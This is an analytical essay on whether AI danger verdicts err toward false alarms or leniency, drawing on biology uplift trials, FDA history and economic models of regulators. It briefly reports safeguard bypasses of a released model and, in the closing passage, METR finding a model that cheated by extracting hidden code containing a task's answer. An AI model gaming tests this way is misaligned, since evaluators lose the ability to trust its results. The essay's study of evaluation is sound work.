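A year without incidents would be modest evidence of a false alarm after an unprotected release, but almost none after the filters and repairs, because they might have prevented the harm. The company faces the same difficulty as the engineers who repaired computers before 2000.

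The new classifier can also raise false alarms by blocking harmless requests, but these are easier to discover. A programmer who asks for help with a routine bug fix and gets a notice from the filter knows the request was blocked and can complain. When a company withholds a whole model, nobody outside the company can point to a specific task it would have done.

### Gary Marcus and the absence of catastrophe

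In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats the June release as proof that the sceptics had been right. Two months after the panic over Mythos, he writes, the world had not ended, and Anthropic was selling a model it had recently called too dangerous, with some guardrails added. He sees a pattern, going back to GPT-2, of a company frightening the public, enjoying the publicity and then releasing the product anyway. Several of the same people, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time of GPT-2.

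The comparison is partly fair. OpenAI's concern about GPT-2 seems to have been exaggerated, at least for unskilled attackers. A company can also gain from describing its product as frighteningly powerful, so there is reason to demand better evidence for its warnings. But a warning can bring good publicity and still be true, so the motive does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos.

The two months without a catastrophe show very little about whether the warning was right, because it concerned what would happen if everyone had Mythos, and Anthropic had restricted the model to some 50 organisations throughout that time. The later release doesn't contradict the earlier restriction either, since a company might consistently judge a model too dangerous to sell without a filter in April and safe enough to sell with one in June.

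Saying "the world has not ended" also sets too high a standard for harm. The danger was that attackers would find and exploit more software flaws, which could happen without any single disaster. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 recorded software flaws in 2026 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

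Although the share is steady, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is about 1,400 exploited, compared with roughly 700 in 2025. If only defenders had benefited from AI, by finding thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker cared about, the number exploited would have stayed near 700 and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

These figures do not prove that Anthropic's warning was right. They count flaws, but don't measure how many victims each flaw affected or how much damage attackers did. They also don't show which flaws attackers found with AI, let alone with Mythos. Attackers may have used the cheap models that Aisle and Venables describe, which would support the view that restricting Mythos made little difference. Still, the doubling is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing bad happened in 2026, and few people waiting for a catastrophe would have noticed it.

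### Randomized trials with novices in biology

An uplift study can test a verdict that a model is dangerous without waiting for an attack. The largest randomized one in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a safety course and a short introduction to language models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group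 each participant was in.

The trial is directly relevant to a judgment about a model's danger because one of the available models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under its ASL-3 protections a month earlier as a precaution. Participants used the models without safety classifiers.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

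| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models did not help people finish the core tasks, though the researchers and the forecasters had expected them to more than double the success rate. METR (2026), whose staff helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once people had seen the results and each other's predictions. The trial is some of the best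 evidence that experts had overestimated how much the models of 2025 could help a beginner.

Active Site's trial is still weak evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a beginner's chance of success by three quarters, or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

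The models looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. They broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group reached the step. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

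*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that researchers decide before a trial how large an increase in ability would be worrying, for example fivefold. If the trial finds no significant difference, they can then check whether its results exclude an increase that large. The Active Site results exclude a fivefold increase in completing the core tasks, for the participants and models tested, but they do not exclude a doubling. Whether the trial exposed a false alarm therefore depends partly on how much help would count as "significant" under Anthropic's threshold.

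A reanalysis in November 2026 complicated the result further. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 and then assemble them. The original study counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the others lacked manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, not 21%.

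The models had often given bad advice on this task, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 2025 failures were therefore partly due to flaws in the models that later versions could correct. Judging Opus 4 dangerous could have been a false alarm even if the same judgment about a model released a year later was correct.

It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with such changes. METR notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of a leading set of test questions, but it took a team of four more than a year. METR recommends running such trials every six months alongside quicker tests. It also warns that the trials may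 understate what a model can do, since participants have little time to learn how to use it well. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model.

Studies done entirely on a computer find much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without language models on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

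This study also has weaknesses. Ten of the participants answered most of the written and multiple-choice questions, and the researchers alternated these participants between the two conditions instead of assigning the conditions at random. A few participants found some of the questions online. Above all, answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory work, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately.

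Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4 also concerned planning rather than doing. Zhang and colleagues note that the company's trial of AI help with planning to acquire biological weapons contributed to the ASL-3 decision, and that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) surveys such studies and lists a 2.53-fold improvement with Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with the smaller Sonnet 4. Two 2024 studies of older models found no significant improvement. The later laboratory trial does not contradict the figure for Opus 4, because a model can help someone write a much better plan that the person still cannot carry out.

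Some developers now compare a new model with an existing one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either an early version of the new model Beam or an older rival, Kimi K3. The comparison is meant to measure what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available, which is the right thing to measure for a release decision. But even if the two models gave similar help, that would not show that either is safe. The trial also involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

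### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, Axios reported on AI models that the companies that built them may never release. If such a model is judged dangerous, almost none of the tests described above can check that judgment. The public cannot use the model, firms like Aisle have no showcased results to replicate, and researchers cannot give it to novices unless the company grants them access.

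Outsiders may not even know that a company has judged a model dangerous. A company might keep a model internal because it considers the model dangerous, because the model costs too much to run, or because it would rather use the model for its own research than share it with competitors. If the company gives no reason, outsiders can't tell whether it raised a false alarm. If it does cite danger, it may also have had other reasons, and might have withheld the model even if the tests had found nothing.

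The company can still retest the model or invite evaluators to do so. Other developers will probably release something equally capable before long, which would provide an indirect test. The chip company Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times as large within six months of OpenAI's decision to withhold the original. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, AI hacking abilities would grow almost sixfold in a year, so a model withheld for its hacking skills could soon look ordinary. If the public then used models of similar ability without serious harm, the original warning would become less credible.

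Comparing a withheld model with later, released ones requires a record of what the withheld model could do, which OpenAI, for one, has not promised to publish. Even with such a record, the comparison might come after years of repairs and better filters. The later models' harmless use would then show that the world could cope with such abilities by that time, but not whether it could have coped when the company decided to withhold the earlier model.

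## The case that evaluators will be too cautious

If missed dangers come to light more often than false alarms, an evaluator who fears blame has a reason to flag too many models. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, have made this argument about drug regulation since the 1970s:

1. A harmful drug that the FDA approves has visible victims.
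2. Nobody can identify the patients who die because the FDA refused or delayed a good drug.
3. Congress, the press and the public punish officials only for errors they can see.
4. Officials therefore refuse or delay too many drugs.

### Fear of blame at the FDA

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates the argument with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills him, television reporters interview his parents and people blame the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors will probably never know. Wrongly approving a drug also tends to be corrected, because deaths lead to complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews, while wrongly refusing one causes no particular event that would make anyone reconsider.

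Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, describes how this affected one decision in an article for the Hoover Institution. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was reviewing human insulin, the first drug made by gene splicing. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, while the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller waited until the supervisor went on vacation, then persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign. The story is good evidence of the motive, but Miller is a critic of the agency, and the insulin was not delayed for long.

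The best-known testimony comes from a 1974 speech by Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner from 1973 to 1976. He said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

Schmidt had been through one such hearing that August, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). He brought a long written response to the charge that Americans got new drugs later than other people. But the day before, eleven current and former FDA employees had testified that managers harassed or transferred staff who opposed approvals, and Senator Edward Kennedy questioned him mainly about that. In his written statement, Schmidt promised that in difficult cases the agency would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". In an oral history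 that the FDA recorded in 1985, he called the hearing a "planned ambush". Answering the charges took weeks of senior officials' time that they could have spent approving drugs.

Fear of criticism was only one cause of the FDA's long approval times. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the major causes included vague guidelines, scientific disagreements, slow feedback from the FDA and incomplete applications from companies. The other factors it listed included intense scrutiny by Congress and consumers, and the FDA's conservative approach.

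### Drugs that other countries sold first

Comparing countries can expose false alarms in drug regulation, because one country may allow a drug for years while another keeps it off the market. AI evaluation mostly lacks such comparisons. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and estimated that the late arrival of one heart drug, the beta-blocker alprenolol, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting consider such claims plausible, but note that the claims were not based on a rigorous statistical method and that, as far as they knew in 2007, nobody had confirmed or refuted them.

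A 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1974 that the law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by about 60% and delayed the rest by two years or more.

Schmidt's written statement to the U.S. Senate included the FDA's comparison of new drugs. The United States introduced 295 between 1960 and 1973.

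| Country | New drugs introduced, 1960–73 | Of these, not yet sold in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| England | 411 | 186 |
| France | 467 | 283 |
| Germany | 432 | 211 |

When the FDA added Italy and Japan to its comparison, it counted 590 foreign drugs that Americans could not buy. These figures make the FDA look very cautious, though England lacked 404 of the same drugs and so lagged too by this measure. No company had applied to test 394 of the 590 on people in the United States, so the FDA could not have refused those drugs. Its critics could reply that strict rules had discouraged companies from applying.

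It is also unclear how many of the missing drugs mattered. Wardell listed 100 of them as important, and the industry analyst Paul de Haen listed 110, but only 26 drugs were on both lists. The FDA argued that only one of the missing drugs, a treatment for a bone disease, was a breakthrough for which Americans had no equally effective alternative. It also disputed the effect of the 1962 law. New drugs had started to become rarer in the late 1950s, and in other countries as well, while the number that offered a real improvement had stayed roughly constant. But FDA staff had made most of the judgements about which drugs were real improvements, so they were assessing the results of their own agency's decisions.

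Schmidt later conceded part of the critics' case. In the FDA oral history, he recalled that officials had been denying any delay and that he told them to stop. The heart drug division had approved nothing "year after year after year". He did not blame this on caution, and he thought reorganising the division had helped.

Extra testing delays drugs but also stops some bad ones, so delay alone does not show that a regulator is too strict. By convention, a trial must give an ineffective drug no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter limit would stop more bad drugs, but trials of the same size would then reject more good ones. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) estimates the limit that would minimise the total expected harm to patients from both errors, given how severe the disease is. The best limit was about 28% for pancreatic cancer, which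 is usually fatal and hard to treat, and about 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

By this calculation, the usual standard is far too strict for some diseases and somewhat too lenient for others. Fear of visible victims could explain why it is too strict for some, but not why it is too lenient for others. Applying one conventional limit to every disease would explain both.

### Objections from the FDA's history

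The victims of a bad drug are not always visible. In September 2004 Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter and Ting report that an FDA epidemiologist held the drug responsible for 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient died of one would have had little reason to suspect the drug, and it took a controlled trial to reveal the pattern. A swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976 exposed the agency to blame much faster because it caused a rare form of paralysis.

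Harm can also appear too late to affect the officials responsible. Schmidt gave the U.S. Senate the example of diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that doctors prescribed in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriages. A 1971 study linked it to vaginal cancer in the patients' daughters, 15 to 20 years after the treatment.

The patients who lose from a refusal are sometimes visible too, because they organise. Public anger over slow approvals during the HIV epidemic led to reform of the FDA in the 1990s, according to *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008). A Cato Institute essay on consumer power argues that consumers have far more influence over the agency than they had half a century ago. But patients cannot campaign for a drug they have never heard of. Miller regards the AIDS campaigners as an exception and complains that regulators favour groups that are good at applying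 pressure.

The drug's maker always knows about a refusal and can estimate the lost sales. But another article from the Cato Institute argues that drug companies seldom protest, for fear of antagonising the FDA or alarming their investors. The article criticises the agency for withholding approval from eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016, after patients' families had campaigned for it.

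Schmidt's remark about Congress no longer holds. In 2016 a Senate committee held a hearing on obstacles to patients' access to new treatments, and the witnesses included Gulfo, a physician who has studied the FDA's mission. The Pink Sheet's *Hill Hearing Casts Spotlight On FDA Drug Approval Process* describes another hearing, where the FDA official Janet Woodcock defended the agency against complaints that it was too slow. At a Senate hearing after Vioxx, one speaker warned that overreacting could be as dangerous as doing nothing.

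Even in 1974, the pressure on an FDA official depended on rank, so a commissioner might fear Congress while a junior reviewer feared the commissioner's staff. The employees who testified that August said their superiors questioned their judgement only when they turned a drug down. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, denied that approvals and refusals were treated differently, but acknowledged that a refusal took more work to write. The letter had to list every deficiency, and the company could challenge it in court. Crout also said that senior officials, whose names the public knew, did not want "another thalidomide" on their consciences, referring to a sedative that had caused severe birth defects.

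A later survey of the FDA's medical officers by the consumer group Public Citizen also found pressure to approve. Eight officers reported 14 occasions in three years when they were told not to give an advisory committee their own opinion or data that might have made approval less likely.

A regulator may also be too strict with some companies and too lenient with others. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. At each stage, the company can run another experiment, submit the drug or give up. The regulator sees the results and also draws conclusions from the company's choice.

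Suppose a company submits a drug after only a few experiments. If the company is small, experiments are expensive for it, so the regulator suspects it stopped early to save money and is more likely to refuse approval. The regulator is more trusting of a large company, which could have afforded further tests. As a result, it approves more bad drugs from large companies and rejects more good drugs from small ones. The pattern reverses after many experiments, because a small company is unlikely to have paid for them all unless it believed in the drug.

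Carpenter and Ting found support for the predictions about bad approvals in about 25 years of FDA decisions. They couldn't test the predictions about wrongful refusals, because wrongly refused drugs leave no record like the warnings and withdrawals that follow bad approvals.

Supporters of faster approval also point to the 1990s, when companies began paying fees to fund the FDA's reviews. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reports that the agency approved more drugs and later withdrew more, but the proportion withdrawn did not rise. If the extra drugs were no worse than the earlier ones, some of the earlier delay served no purpose. However, withdrawals reflect only the dangers that someone has discovered, and Vioxx was on sale for about five years before it was withdrawn.

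### Whether missed dangers in AI are visible

When an AI model helps a criminal, the harm it adds often looks like harm that happens anyway, as it did with Vioxx but not with the swine flu vaccine. This harm is even harder to trace than harm from a drug, because drug investigators at least have prescriptions to show who took what. The evaluators who cleared Heron might therefore never learn of their mistake.

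Outsiders can embarrass AI evaluators by exposing a missed danger before anyone is harmed. The Amazon researchers who got round Claude Fable 5's safeguards knew which model they had tested and which company had cleared it, so they did not have to trace an attack. The government's order came three days after the release. An outsider would find it much harder to show in three days that an approved drug was unsafe.

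The premise that missed dangers are visible is therefore strongest for dangers that an outsider can easily demonstrate on a released model, such as hacking skills and weak filters. An evaluator who clears such a model can expect thousands of people to look for mistakes. The premise is much weaker in biology, where a convincing demonstration may take months in a laboratory. If evaluators cared only about embarrassment, they would be more cautious about hacking than about biological weapons, even though a biological attack could kill far more people.

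### Who loses when a company withholds a model

People who lose out when a model is withheld are more visible if the public already knows about the model. The June order took Fable 5 away from customers who were using it, and they knew at once what they had lost. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, businesses without access could also name the product they lacked and read about what it could do. If a company keeps a model secret, its potential users, like Tommy's parents, don't know what they are missing.

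Some of the people who lose out remain hidden in all three cases. A medical researcher might have used a withheld model to find a treatment two years earlier. Neither the researcher nor the patients who would have benefited can know this.

The developer's own loss is easy for it to see. Suppose withholding Heron would cost its maker $50 million in profit and cost customers another $200 million in benefits beyond the price they would have paid. The company's managers will have the $50 million in their budget, and the sales staff will probably remind them of it, but nobody will present a figure for the $200 million. A company that considers only its profits would count a fifth of the total loss, while an outside official with no budget at stake might count none of it.

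When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the drug company loses money but the FDA does not. An AI developer usually employs the evaluators and makes the release decision itself, so the people who judge the danger work for the organisation that would lose sales. The claim that nobody sees the cost of a false alarm is therefore largely untrue for them.

### Which evaluators are in the FDA's position

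A government official with the power to block a model comes closest to the position of an FDA official. Government officials do not lose revenue when they stop a release, but they could face a legislative inquiry if they allowed one and an attack followed. However, a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so an official who hesitates causes a delay that few people notice. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government intervened, so officials had to issue an order, which the company and its customers could dispute. An AI official who hesitates in that situation leaves the model on sale. The drug argument would apply much more fully if the government had to approve every model before its release.

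Such a government might also repeat the pattern in Carpenter and Ting's model. AI companies often have only days or weeks to test a finished model. If officials trusted brief tests more when they came from a large developer, they would tend to clear too many dangerous models from large companies and refuse too many harmless ones from small companies. This is an extrapolation, since Carpenter and Ting's model was designed for drug companies and depends on the regulator knowing less than the company.

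Government institutes and non-profits that only give advice have some of the same incentives. They don't profit from a release, and a mistaken reassurance could damage their reputation. But they can protect themselves by stating their doubts, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks. They will probably issue more warnings and hedged verdicts, but models will be withheld only if the developer or a government acts on them. Evaluators who depend on a developer for fees or access also have a reason not to displease it, so the argument applies less to them.

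Publishing a warning can also bring criticism even if nobody has shown it to be false. Gary Marcus mocked Anthropic's warning about Mythos two months after the company made it, when there was very little evidence either way. Miller argues similarly about the swine flu vaccine that, for a regulator, an apparent error is "much the same thing" as a real one. So the premise that only missed dangers are punished is doubtful for a famous company that announces its warnings. It is more plausible when a verdict is unannounced, because outsiders can't criticize a warning they don't know about.

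A developer's own evaluators are least like FDA officials when finding a model dangerous would stop its release. They are freer to be cautious when the finding only leads to added safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic could flag Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and still sell it, though the safeguards used some computing power and blocked a few requests. In such cases, evaluators may raise many false alarms while the company withholds few models.

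Lawsuits could make in-house evaluators more cautious. Schmidt argued in the FDA oral history that if the agency disappeared, drug companies would probably test their products at least as much as before, because their lawyers would fear enormous awards to injured patients. A hospital attacked by criminals using Heron might similarly sue the model's developer, while people who would have benefited from a withheld model would have no claim. Developers would then have much the same reason as the FDA to be too cautious, but only if courts held them liable for criminals' use of their models and victims could prove which model the criminals had used.

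## The case that evaluators will be too lenient

The argument about drug approval depends on patients never learning that a refusal harmed them. But the drug's maker notices a refusal, and it usually knows its product better than the official does. If the maker protests only against mistakes that hurt it, an official who dislikes criticism has a reason to give in. The economists Clare Leaver and Canice Prendergast each built a model of this pressure. Neither wrote about AI, but much of their reasoning applies to AI evaluators.

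### Leaver's model of "minimal squawk"

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, considers an official who regulates an electricity company's prices. The *American Economic Review* published Leaver's article in 2009. The official takes no bribes and wants to decide well, but also wants the good opinion of professional peers and future employers. Events unfold in five steps:

1. The company's costs are either low or high, with equal probability, and only the company knows which.
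2. The official receives an imperfect signal of the costs. Able officials get more accurate signals than less able ones. Officials know their own ability, but nobody else does.
3. The official is either tough (starts a review to cut prices) or generous (does nothing). Toughness is right if costs are low, and generosity is right if they are high.
4. If the official was tough and costs were high, the company publicises the mistake, as it had threatened to do. It never comments on generous decisions.
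5. The official's peers see the decision and any complaint, and judge how able the official is.

Suppose that half of all officials are able and get the right signal 90% of the time, while the other half get it 60% of the time. If everyone follows their signal, the peers will draw these conclusions:

| What the peers see | Probability that the official is able |
|---|---|
| A generous decision | 50% |
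| A tough decision and no complaint | 60% |
| A tough decision that the company exposes as a mistake | 20% |

An able official whose signal shows low costs can be tough with confidence. Being tough gives this official a 90% chance of a reputation of 60% and a 10% chance of a reputation of 20%. The average is 56%, compared with 50% for being generous. For a less able official with the same signal, the average from being tough is only 44%. Generosity protects this official's reputation because nobody finds out whether a generous decision was right.

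The less able official still has a reason to be tough, because the signal is right more often than not. Being generous would cut the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 40%. With these numbers, the official is generous only if they value being regarded as certainly able more than about 3.3 times as much as making one correct decision.

But less able officials cannot always be generous. If they were, the peers would conclude that any tough official was able, even after a complaint, and that a generous official had only a one-in-three chance of being able. Every less able official would then want to be tough. In Leaver's solution, when their signal shows low costs, they are sometimes tough and sometimes generous, so neither choice is clearly better for them.

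The resulting bias may be small. In this example, even a less able official who cared only about reputation would be tough about 87% of the time when the signal called for it. That figure would fall towards 50% if able officials were almost always right and less able ones did little better than guessing.

The bias depends on one-sided publicity. Leaver shows that it disappears if the company exposes every mistake or none. If the company exposed only mistaken generosity, less able officials would become too tough instead.

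### The test on American electricity regulators

In the United States, state commissions decide what electricity companies may charge. A company whose costs rise can ask for a review, so the commission's main choice is whether to start one when costs fall. If it does, the company's cost data come out at a hearing and outsiders can see whether the review was justified, but they learn very little if the commission does nothing.

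Leaver tested the model by comparing commissioners who served terms of different lengths. A commissioner with a short term will soon depend on the opinion of future employers, so the model predicts that longer terms lead to more reviews when costs are falling. Under the rival theory, regulatory capture, companies buy favourable decisions. Corrupt relationships take time to build, so longer terms would lead to fewer reviews.

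The data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Longer terms were associated with more reviews, which contradicts the capture theory. Lengthening a term from five years to six was associated with an average rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly probability of a review. The rise was about 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no change where costs had risen most.

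Evidence from states that shortened their terms supports the same conclusion. Pennsylvania, for example, cut its term from ten years to five in 1986. In the five states that changed their terms, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. The 26-percentage-point difference between these declines is only weakly significant.

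An extra year of term was also associated with household prices that were 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which Leaver converts into a saving of about $20 per household a year. This is probably too high, because it assumes that a household used 105 million British thermal units of electricity a year, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times what an American household uses today. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7.

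Experience might also explain the results, since commissioners who serve longer may become better at running reviews. Leaver replies that reviews became less common as soon as states cut commissioners' terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. But Leaver did not follow individual commissioners, which would have separated the two explanations more cleanly. The records often did not show whether a company or a commission had started a review. If companies seeking higher prices had started most of the extra reviews, longer terms should have gone with higher prices, but they went with lower ones.

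### Prendergast and the complaints that nobody makes

Leaver's company chooses its threats strategically, but *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that a similar bias can arise from ordinary complaints. Many officials decide who receives something that almost everyone wants, such as a visa, a medical procedure or freedom from arrest. People will complain if they are wrongly refused but not if they wrongly receive the benefit, so the official's superiors hear only about the wrongful refusals.

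Suppose an official has evidence that an application should be refused, and such evidence is right 80% of the time. A refusal has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the applicant complains, the superiors investigate and the official is punished. If the official grants the application, there is an 80% chance that the decision is wrong, but nobody complains. If the superiors check one in five grants, the risk of punishment is 16% (80% × 20%), compared with 20% for refusing, so the official is safer granting the application even though that is probably the wrong decision.

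The superiors can make honesty the safer choice by checking more unchallenged grants or investigating fewer complaints. Prendergast finds that the best policy does both, even though the complaints are justified. If the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability, the superiors in this example should investigate 95% of complaints instead of all of them, and check 24% of unchallenged grants instead of 20%. They should ignore more of the valid complaints when the official is less competent. If the official's evidence is right only 60% of the time, the figures become 79% of complaints and 53% of unchallenged grants.

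Agencies may also make officials wait until they are surer of their decisions, so that they have less to fear from a complaint. The resulting agency is slow, ignores some legitimate grievances and refuses more applicants than it would if officials did not fear complaints. In one version of the model, it also investigates more cases but corrects fewer mistakes.

Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles police. In 1998 the department began to investigate every complaint against its officers, up from between 50% and 70%, according to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, and by 2001 drug arrests had fallen by about half. Prendergast concludes that officers avoided confronting suspects to stay out of trouble. The timing supports this, but the study covers one city during a police scandal, and some of the arrests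 officers stopped making may have been unjustified.

### Developers as the people who expose false alarms

Suppose an outside evaluator wrongly flags Heron as dangerous. Unlike the public, Heron's developer has the model, the test records and engineers who may know what went wrong. It can repeat the tests, invite another evaluator, or show that a rival's model already on sale can do the same things. People are therefore much more likely to discover a false alarm when the developer disputes it than when the developer raised it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

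If the evaluator wrongly clears Heron, its developer may be the first to notice but has little reason to announce the error. Some developers disclose such errors anyway, as Anthropic did with the gap in its filters against biological weapons. Unlike a guilty suspect who escapes arrest, the developer would prefer a correct clearance to a mistaken one, because an attack with Heron could bring it lawsuits and new regulation. But the hospitals would bear much of the damage, so the developer may still accept more risk than the public would.

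A developer can quickly contest a verdict that its model is dangerous. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company objected that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the reported technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

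The protest may well have been justified. Anthropic said that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same abilities, a claim that other researchers could test. It also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter of 14 June in which security specialists asked the government to reconsider. The letter shows that people outside the company shared its objections, but AI Village's account of the flaw relied on Anthropic's statement and therefore does not independently confirm the facts.

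Anthropic stressed that no tester had found a universal way round Fable 5's safeguards. But SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Xander Davies, who leads such testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that the team had made "substantial progress" towards one.

Leaver and Prendergast both leave out disputes over whether the evaluator was right. Leaver's company can only reveal the truth or say nothing, and Prendergast assumes that an investigation always finds the right answer. AI developers can also protest against a correct verdict, and outsiders may need months to find out who is right. This could make evaluators more timid, because even a sound warning may start a public fight. Outsiders may also learn to discount protests from companies with a product to sell, which would weaken the threat.

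### Control of access

An AI developer can choose which outsiders test its models, whereas an electricity company can't choose its regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide what access outsiders get, which often means only sending the model questions and reading its answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI, a research institute, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

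In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. He blamed this dependence for evaluators' short testing times and limited access. An evaluator who needs a new invitation for every model is much like a commissioner with a very short term. Individual testers who hope to work for a developer next also resemble Leaver's officials, who care what future employers think.

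Developers have promised evaluators a more secure position, but they still set the terms. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four organisations OpenAI chose in November but argues that their agreements fall short of this pledge. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that disputes over what evaluators may publish already threaten the independence of such arrangements.

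Most evaluators already work for the developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the safety documents that developers publish with their models, and found that 68% were internal. Developers also funded some of the outside organisations that helped to evaluate their models. An in-house team that flags Heron will have to defend the verdict to managers and colleagues who wanted to sell the model, even if the public never protests.

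### Whether fear has softened a verdict

AI evaluators depend on developers, which gives them a motive to be lenient. But no published case shows an evaluator weakening a danger verdict because it feared a complaint or the loss of access.

Some evaluators have published findings that developers would not welcome. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model had extracted hidden code containing a task's expected answer. METR has also publicly disputed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic still gave it unusually deep access later in the year.

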